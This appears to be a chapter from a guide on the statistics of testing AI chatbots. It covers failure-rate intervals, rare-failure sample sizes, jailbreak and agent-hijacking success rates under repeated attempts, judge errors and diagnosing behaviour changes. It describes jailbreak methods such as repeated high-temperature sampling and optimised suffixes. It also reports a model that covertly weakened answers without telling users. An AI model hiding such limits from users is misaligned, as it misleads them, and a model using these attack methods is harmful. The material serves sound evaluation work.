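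The leaked record is a finding of this kind. The school has promised that no pupil can read another's record, so one leak breaks the promise. A low rate would be little comfort, because an attacker who succeeds once in 500 attempts can script 500 attempts.

Some findings depend on how often a failure happens, which a single transcript cannot show. The school needs a failure rate to know how many pupils the chatbot wrongly refuses, whether a repair worked, or which of two chatbots is safer.

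### Seven failures in fifty trials

The usual model for such counts is the binomial. It assumes that every trial fails with the same probability p and that no trial affects another. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Suppose the chatbot fails in 7 of 50 trials, or 14%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from 5.8% to 26.7%. If the true rate were 5.8%, seven or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 26.7%, seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Over many repeated experiments, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

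Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.4% to 23.6% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples, and when a test finds no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the product never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 trials, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That paper and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 7.0% to 26.2% in the example. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, which seems acceptable when the number will support a security claim.

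If the chatbot fails in none of 100 trials, the tester needs only an upper bound on the failure rate, p. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound. The bound covers only the kinds of request that the tester sent, so it doesn't apply to a failure that needs a secret trigger phrase.

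### Did the repair work?

Suppose the operator repairs the chatbot and the tester counts 2 failures in 50 new trials, down from 7 in 50 before the repair. Fisher's exact test, the card-dealing calculation used earlier for the word "virus", gives a p-value of 0.16, so the results do not clearly differ.

They do not show that the repair failed, either, because the test was small. One failure after the repair would have given a p-value of 0.06, and only a result of no failures in 50 trials would have brought it below 0.05, to about 0.01. If the true rates were 14% and 4%, the tester would need roughly 150 trials before the repair and 150 after it to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A tester who expects to check a repair should therefore run more trials at the start than the initial finding requires, because nobody can test the old version once the operator has replaced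 it.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Let ε be the failure rate. The probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − ε)^n. To see at least one failure with probability 1 − η, the tester needs (1 − ε)^n to be no greater than η. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/η) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/η) / ε

The last step works because −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small.

| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Trials for a 99% chance |
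|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A test with 100 trials has a 1% chance of revealing a one-in-10,000 failure, and even a test with 10,000 trials has a 37% chance of missing it. Yet a product that answers a million questions a day would fail this way about 100 times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even one-in-a-billion failures could be numerous if a billion people ran agents continuously.

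Seeing a failure once also gives a poor estimate of its rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. Even with that many runs, the exact interval for the rate is about 3 to 16 per 100,000, a fivefold range.

Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling. It draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each output by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the altered one. An outsider who receives only text cannot calculate that ratio. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a small set is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates how the highest probabilities would grow in a larger set. When it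 used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That can help a tester decide where to look, but it is too imprecise to certify that a failure is rarer than one in 10,000.

### Fifty trials that are really five

All these calculations assume independent trials. If the tester asks ten times in one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers each time, so it may repeat its first refusal. Trials can also lose their independence when the software caches a reply and returns it to everyone who sends the same question.

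Suppose a tester runs 50 trials in five groups of ten, with each group in a single conversation. The effective number of trials is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 trials contain about as much information as 9 independent ones. If a cache returned the same reply ten times in each group, ρ would be 1 and the effective number of trials would be five.

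Starting a new conversation for each trial prevents earlier trials in a conversation from affecting later ones. Replies that match word for word suggest caching, though a model at temperature zero may also repeat itself without a cache. When trials have to be grouped, the analysis must account for the grouping. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped data gave unreliable intervals in small samples, and they recommend Bayesian models that let each group have its own failure rate.

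The product can also change during the test. If the chatbot fails in none of the first 25 trials and 7 of the next 25, the overall rate of 14% may not be the failure rate of any version tested. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for that split, provided the tester chose the dividing point in advance. Testers need to record the time of every trial to make this comparison, and there are more sensitive tests for silent model changes. The random ordering recommended earlier for comparing two prompts also guards against mistaking such a change for a difference between the prompts.

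### Prompts chosen after seeing the results

Testers usually try many prompts and pursue those that produce failures. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true failure rate of 10%, and the tester tries each one ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one prompt produces three or more failures. If the tester reports only that prompt's results, the product appears to fail at least 30% of the time. The tester can correct this by discarding the results that led to the prompt's selection and measuring its failure rate in new trials.

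The same problem arises when an attacker optimises prompts automatically. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes a way to handle it. CAISI and the UK's AISI developed attacks on a random subset of tasks in a simulated office, then measured them on tasks they had held back. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. Selection on the test tasks cannot explain the difference, because the new attacks were developed on other tasks.

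Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a different design, in which an automated attacker trained against earlier models in 40 coding scenarios and then attacked the new model in the same scenarios. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the scenario. But attacks tuned against older models may be weaker against the new one, so the measured attack success rate could be higher or lower than a realistic attacker's.

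### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is often the share of goals that an attacker achieved, but the number of attempts allowed per goal can vary widely. When CAISI tried each of five hijacking tasks once, the average success rate was 57%. With 25 attempts at each task, it was 80%. A reader who compared one product's single-attempt rate with another's 25-attempt rate might see a difference in safety that doesn't exist.

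Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known jailbreaking study compared two methods using different numbers of attempts. In that study, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat. An older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. They generated one reply to each prompt with the older method, but 392 with their own, and used a scoring model to select the one most likely to count as a success. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

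Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would not fix the comparison, because the two percentages estimate different things. They use the term "conceptual coherence" for the requirement that the underlying quantities be comparable. To meet it, a tester must define the success criteria, the range of attack goals, the conditions and the number of attempts.

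They also tested how much of a sophisticated attack's success could come from repetition alone. They took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model. A new attack should therefore have to beat simple repetition.

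A tester cannot convert a one-attempt failure rate into a many-attempt rate without knowing how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 10% of first attempts. In one, every prompt has a 10% chance of causing a failure on each attempt, so after 50 attempts per prompt, more than 99% of prompts will have caused at least one. In the other, a tenth of the prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 10% regardless of the number of attempts.

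Real products are somewhere in between. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 27 would have had at least one success. The successes must therefore have clustered in a few weak scenarios, and knowing this helps in deciding what to repair. For Claude Mythos 5, an added safeguard reduced successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but a reader given only one of these measures would see either a slight improvement or a slight deterioration.

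Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to model how the chance of success varies between prompts. Under this model, the share of prompts that remain unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller when more prompts are almost immune. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The fitted α applies only to that attack, product, judge and set of prompts.

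### Errors in judging the replies

Even when definitions are comparable, the measurements can be wrong. For example, some "harmful" test prompts are harmless, so a chatbot that properly answers them is scored as unsafe. The 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

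Someone or something must also decide whether each reply is a failure. Testers with thousands of replies usually give this job to a judge, often another language model. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it clears. If the true failure rate is θ, the expected measured rate is

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

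Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two products that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of replies from each. If the judge flags 76% of real failures and 16% of acceptable replies from the first product, but 90% and 30% from the second, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Equal accuracy on both products therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one study they cite, an attack was more successful against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against Claude Haiku according to a rule-based judge (40% and 24%), but less successful according to a ChatGPT judge (36% and 64%).

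False alarms matter most when failures are rare or attempts are many. If a product never fails but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies, and those errors are independent, the judge would report a success for 98% of prompts after 392 attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels of replies from four models under five kinds of attack. It found that judges performed on average only slightly better than chance, and that attacks based on mass sampling benefited disproportionately from false alarms. The sample included only replies that an initial judge had flagged. Judges would look better on an ordinary mixture with many plain refusals, but flagged replies determine an attack's reported success.

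Human labels also depend on a definition. In that study, labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions would not have worked. A tester who counted only usable instructions as harmful would get a lower rate from the same replies.

When the judge's error rates are known, the tester can reverse the formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

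θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the count of 7 failures in 50 came from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%, because most of the seven were probably false alarms. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. This removes false alarms but does not add back the failures the judge missed, and the language-model judges in that study missed many.

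The tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled replies, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a specificity of 70%, a sensitivity of 90% and a measured rate of 30%, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled replies, even with unlimited test data. The correction still works if failures become more or less common, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these rates do not, in general, carry over from one agent to another. A tester comparing two chatbots should therefore have people label a random sample of replies from each, including replies that the judge passed.

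## Choosing between rival explanations of the same behaviour

Testers can measure a failure rate precisely and still not know what causes the failures. Suppose the school's homework chatbot answered the flu-vaccine question in all 20 attempts on Monday, but refused it in 15 of 20 attempts on Thursday. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. But testers can't tell from the counts whether the operator added a filter, the operator edited the system prompt or the provider updated the model.

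A tester chooses between rival explanations of the same behaviour by preserving the evidence, listing what could have produced it, and looking for tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

### Preserving the observation

Besides the input, reply, time and account, the tester should save any earlier messages in the conversation, the response headers, the settings and the model name the service reports. A screenshot usually omits most of this. The tester can also protect a transcript the way investigators of conventional computer crime protect files, by computing a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents) and logging everyone who handles it.

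Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise outside investigators to ask the provider for records early, because an update can remove the version that produced the behaviour. In their invented case of the fraudulent financial assistant, the regulator preserves transcripts and version names, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. They also rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory disappear first, then the input the product assembled for the model. Weights and training data last longest. An outsider usually cannot obtain any of these, so the transcript is the main evidence.

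Two tests under the same model name may not be tests of the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one name in OpenAI's API. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update the model behind a name like this without changing the name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that links a reply to the model version, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. Without such a record, a tester who claims to have tested the same model twice is relying on the provider's label.

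### Explanations at every layer

Before running more tests, the tester should go through the product layer by layer and list the possible explanations. For the vaccine refusals, the list might look like this.

| Layer | Possible explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Earlier requests put the account under extra scrutiny | A fresh account gets an answer |
| Router | A more cautious model now handles some topics | Replies on related topics change in style too |
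| System prompt | The operator restricted the chatbot to mathematics | The chatbot also refuses a question about the French Revolution |
| Retriever | A newly added virology document triggers a filter | A rewording that retrieves other documents gets an answer |
| Guardrail | A new filter blocks the word "virus" | The same question without that word gets an answer |
| Model | The provider updated the model | The bare model endpoint began refusing at about the same time |

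Security testers look for attackers, so they can easily leave out ordinary explanations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list one as a possible cause, that the model worked as built and produced a harmful output without any attack.

All six explanations predict that the same account will get more refusals on Friday, so another day of refusals would not help the tester choose between them. A question about the French Revolution is more useful because most explanations predict an answer, while the system-prompt explanation predicts a refusal. Some explanations predict the same replies as each other to every query a customer can send, so no outside test can separate them.

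### How far one result moves the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours explanation A over explanation B. It is the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose the tester considers two explanations equally likely. Under A, a guardrail returns a message that the operator wrote in advance, so every refusal has the same wording. Under B, the model composes each refusal, and experience with the model suggests that a new refusal matches the previous one word for word half of the time. The tester asks again and gets the same wording. This result is twice as likely under A (probability 1) as under B (probability 0.5), so even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of A. Explanation A is now about 67% likely, so there is still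 a one-in-three chance that blaming the guardrail is wrong. If the odds had started at 10 to 1 against A, they would now be 5 to 1 against.

Five matches in a row favour A over B by less than 32 to 1 if the operator might be running the model at a temperature near zero. At that setting, the model repeats itself almost every time, so each match is about as probable under B as under A. If the tester thinks there is a 20% chance of such a setting under B, the probability of five matches under B is 0.2 + 0.8/32, or 0.225, and the ratio is only 4.4 to 1.

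The ratio also compares only the explanations on the list. If the real cause is a cache returning an old reply, matches will keep raising the odds of a guardrail even though A and B are both wrong. Complaints on social media have a similar weakness, since many people may be repeating one rumour rather than reporting their own observations.

### Changing one factor at a time

Tests give larger likelihood ratios when the tester changes one factor and keeps everything else the same. If the tester switches to a new account, rewords the question, waits until midnight and then gets a good answer, they cannot tell which change mattered.

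One of the most useful comparisons is to send the same question to the bare model endpoint through the provider's API, without the school's software. If the endpoint answers, the product's refusal is probably caused by something the school's product adds, but the school may also be using a different version of the model or different sampling settings. If the endpoint refuses too, the model and the provider's own checks are more likely causes, although the school could also have a filter that blocks the question.

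The tester can then add parts to the endpoint, such as a system prompt that limits it to mathematics. If the endpoint starts refusing, a prompt like this could explain the school's refusals, but the test does not show that the school uses one.

A conclusion should claim only what the tests support. To claim that a guardrail refused the question, the tester needs a result that the other explanations do not predict. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that black-box reports present their findings with low confidence. This seems too sweeping. Low confidence is more appropriate for claims about the cause than for claims about the behaviour, since well-kept transcripts can establish what a product did even after the provider has replaced it.

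### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, and the result seemed to confirm their suspicion.

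In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. The score of 2.4% suggested that the model had not simply lost the ability and started guessing at random, since random guesses would have scored about 50%.

Lost ability and a changed default answer both predict more mistakes on primes. Only a change of default from "prime" to "composite" predicts better accuracy on composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites in the same range, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no small factor made the answer easy. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the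 opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task. Even when a version listed the possible divisors, it usually did not carry out the divisions.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version scored close to 50% because it classified about 99% of the numbers as composite.

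The March version's 84% does not show that it could recognise primes, because a much simpler rule would score about the same. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%. Chen and colleagues did find mostly sound reasoning in eight replies they read closely, and the match with the simple rule may be a coincidence. But the revised test cannot distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that follows the simple rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites can, and the March version did badly on them.

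A changed default does not settle the dispute, because the June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to. The average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June. Asking the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the same request made practically no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change too.

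A second task supports the same explanation. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which leads to 10 and then 1. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and replies shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10. Missing reasoning steps can explain this fall, but a switch between "yes" and "no" cannot, because the correct answer varied.

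None of these results shows that the June version had lost an ability, because a model may still have it even if a particular prompt no longer elicits it. Testing whether the ability was lost would require a prompt that makes the June version write out its work, ideally including the remainder from each division.

The comparison supports a claim about the component. Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to two dated versions through the API, at a temperature of 0.1, so a change in the ChatGPT app cannot explain the difference. Ordinary randomness cannot explain it either. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers to the happy-number questions changed, whereas *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that answers from a single version disagreed with each other at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% in the same study.

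Chen and colleagues counted generated code as successful only if it ran directly, which lowered the newer GPT-4's score because it often added text around the program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this measured formatting rather than the correctness of the code, though they acknowledged that such a change can break an application that depends on the old format. They also reported Zaharia's confirmation that he and his colleagues were not suggesting that the rumour of deliberate cost-cutting was true.

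### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same prompt should always get the same reply, but GPT-4's replies varied. *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI staff were puzzled when a developer asked why, and suspected bugs or small variations in optimised arithmetic.

The article also describes a 2023 blog post by the developer Sherman Chann, who attributed the variation to a sparse mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. If each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens, one user's tokens may displace another's and change the second user's reply, even though the prompt is the same. Chann drew on a Google DeepMind paper about a related design. The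 explanation was plausible, but it depended on GPT-4 being a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrated a different cause. It starts from the fact that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1.

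The order of the additions varies with the batch size, because the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up a sum differently depending on how many requests they are processing together. Other users' traffic therefore changes the final digits of a model's scores. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

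To test this, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines substituted kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

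Replacing the kernels removed the variation while the model and prompt stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the kernels caused it in that system. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the result also counts against a broad version of Chann's explanation, in which that design alone makes replies vary.

The experiment does not, however, rule out Chann's explanation of GPT-4. Tokens compete for places only if the serving system limits how many each expert accepts, and OpenAI's system may have done so even if the one Thinking Machines used did not. GPT-4's replies could also have varied for both reasons. But the 2025 result provides a well-demonstrated alternative explanation, so GPT-4's variation was weak evidence about its architecture.

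Someone who runs the server could separate the two causes by keeping the batch size fixed and changing the other users' prompts. The reply may change if the cause is competition between tokens, but not if it is batch size. An API customer controls neither the size nor the contents of the batch, so cannot run this test. From outside, varying replies at temperature zero are about equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

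A tester should also not take such variation as evidence that a second model is answering or that the operator has been careless. Ensuring identical replies makes the software slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests, and the deterministic version took 42 seconds even after an improvement.

### Claude in 2025: faults in the serving system

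In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's replies had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality to save computing power. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It attributed the problem to three faults in the system that serves the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
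- A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English reply.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable token.

The routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had persistent problems while others had none, which made their reports look contradictory. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

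Outsiders were right that quality had fallen, and some of their observations were good evidence about the cause. Throttling might make replies shorter or less careful, but a fault in token selection is far more likely to insert Thai characters into English text. Those characters therefore give a high likelihood ratio in favour of a fault, although only for the affected replies.

The faults affected both Claude's apps and Anthropic's own API, so a tester who saw both decline might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had changed the model. Amazon's and Google's clouds were a better comparison because they offered the same models on separate serving systems. The misconfiguration and the compiler bug did not affect them, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service. But when only 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's own service were misrouted, a tester needed about 370 independent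 requests for a 95% chance of encountering one, and would still have had to recognise it.

Outsiders could not have known about the compiler bug, and even Anthropic had trouble finding it. The bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and said only that the bug might have affected that model.

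### Claude Code in 2026: changes in the product

The suspicion returned in early 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. The most detailed evidence came from an analysis that Nolan attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had previously read several files before making a change, but now started editing much sooner. She linked this to a fall in "thinking", the reasoning text that a model generates before it acts.

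Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that a recent change had hidden the thinking from users without reducing it, so its absence from stored transcripts did not show that Claude was thinking less. This is a fair objection to the measurements of thinking, but not to the count of files Claude read before editing, which does not depend on the thinking text.

Laurenzo could do this analysis only because the logs still existed. The report's author warned in the same discussion that Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days by default, so most users had only their memories to compare.

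Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April, named three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it on every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
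- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Users were therefore right about the decline, and also right that Anthropic had deliberately reduced the effort Claude Code applied by default. The company's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models can still be true, because it changed how the product used the model and left the model itself unchanged.

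Anthropic maintains that its API was unaffected, so comparing Claude Code with the bare endpoint would have pointed to the product as the source of the problem. Because Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, a user could in principle have recorded its outgoing requests and seen the lower effort setting and the instruction to discard earlier reasoning. Users could also have found the bug by comparing similar sessions resumed after 10 minutes and after 70 minutes, but few would have thought to try this without knowing about the one-hour limit. Anthropic's own staff took more than a week to find the cause.

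The report's author made a stronger claim on Hacker News, that Anthropic varied thinking with server load and hid it. The published evidence does not establish this. A proper test would run the same tasks at the same effort setting during busy and quiet hours for several weeks. Even if thinking clearly fell during busy hours, the test would not reveal the motive. Anthropic said it lowered the default effort mainly to shorten delays, while critics suspected that it wanted to cut costs. Generating fewer tokens does both, so the outputs are consistent with either motive.

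### A provider's account is testimony

Anthropic can read its own logs and code, so its postmortems deserve more weight than outsiders' guesses. It also admits embarrassing mistakes, which a company has little reason to invent, and some details in the postmortems match what users saw independently. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the share of requests that were misrouted and for its denial of throttling.

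Anthropic's account of Claude Code's decline changed during the 2026 episode. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, then said some changes were for users' benefit, and finally acknowledged three missteps. Anthropic also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. This makes a shortage of computing power credible, but doesn't show that the shortage caused the decline.

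The postmortem's account may also be incomplete. Laurenzo dated a large fall in thinking to late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny had pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think, but the postmortem does not list it as a cause. Either the measurement was wrong, as Cherny suggested, or the account leaves something out. The postmortem also does not address complaints, mentioned by InfoQ, that Claude Code passes tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect.

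Commentary based on a postmortem adds little independent support. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded and the models were not to blame, but it was summarising Anthropic's account. InfoQ argues that a user's workaround confirmed the system-prompt line as a cause because it improved the output. However, the workaround targeted five failures at once, so the improvement does not show that this line caused the problem.

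A later case shows that deliberate, invisible limits do occur. In June 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 gave weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, and after protests it apologised and made the restriction visible. It estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sampling ordinary requests would need about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one affected request. Even then, the weakened answer could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error. This case makes hidden limits a more credible explanation for future complaints, but it is not evidence that Anthropic throttled Claude in 2025 or in March 2026.

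The table gives the strongest claim that some of these observations support, and a tempting one that they do not.

| Observation | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The homework chatbot answers 20 of 20 times on Monday and refuses 15 of 20 times on Thursday | Its behaviour on this question changed | The provider updated the model |
| The chatbot refuses, but the bare endpoint answers | Something differs between the two services | The school added a guardrail |
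| GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes falls from 97.6% to 2.4% | The two versions answer this question differently | GPT-4 lost a mathematical ability |
| Replies vary at temperature zero | The service does not give repeatable replies | The model is a mixture of experts |
| Claude Code reads fewer files before editing | Its way of working changed | Anthropic reduced thinking when servers were busy |
| Anthropic denies throttling | Anthropic has made a public commitment that others can hold it to | No throttling took place |

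## Testing which model is answering and whether it has changed

Operators such as the school with the homework chatbot often rent a named model from another company and get back only text. Some buy access from a reseller, which promises to pass their requests on to the model's owner. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $5.00 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. A reseller could charge for Claude and serve Qwen, and no single reply would prove it. Asking the endpoint for its name is little help, because a model can misreport its identity.

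Honest providers also change what customers receive, for instance by updating the model or storing its weights less precisely. Testers therefore need to keep three questions apart:

- Do the endpoint's replies differ from those of a reference, meaning a copy of the model that the tester trusts?
- Which other model do the replies resemble?
- Has the endpoint changed since last week?

An endpoint may differ from the reference only because the provider added a system prompt to the same model. If an endpoint has served the wrong model since January, comparing its outputs with last week's won't reveal the substitution.

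### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing in 2024. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to the reference, collects several replies to each, and runs a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

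MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent replies from the reference, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over many such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two replies are. Model Equality Testing uses a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.
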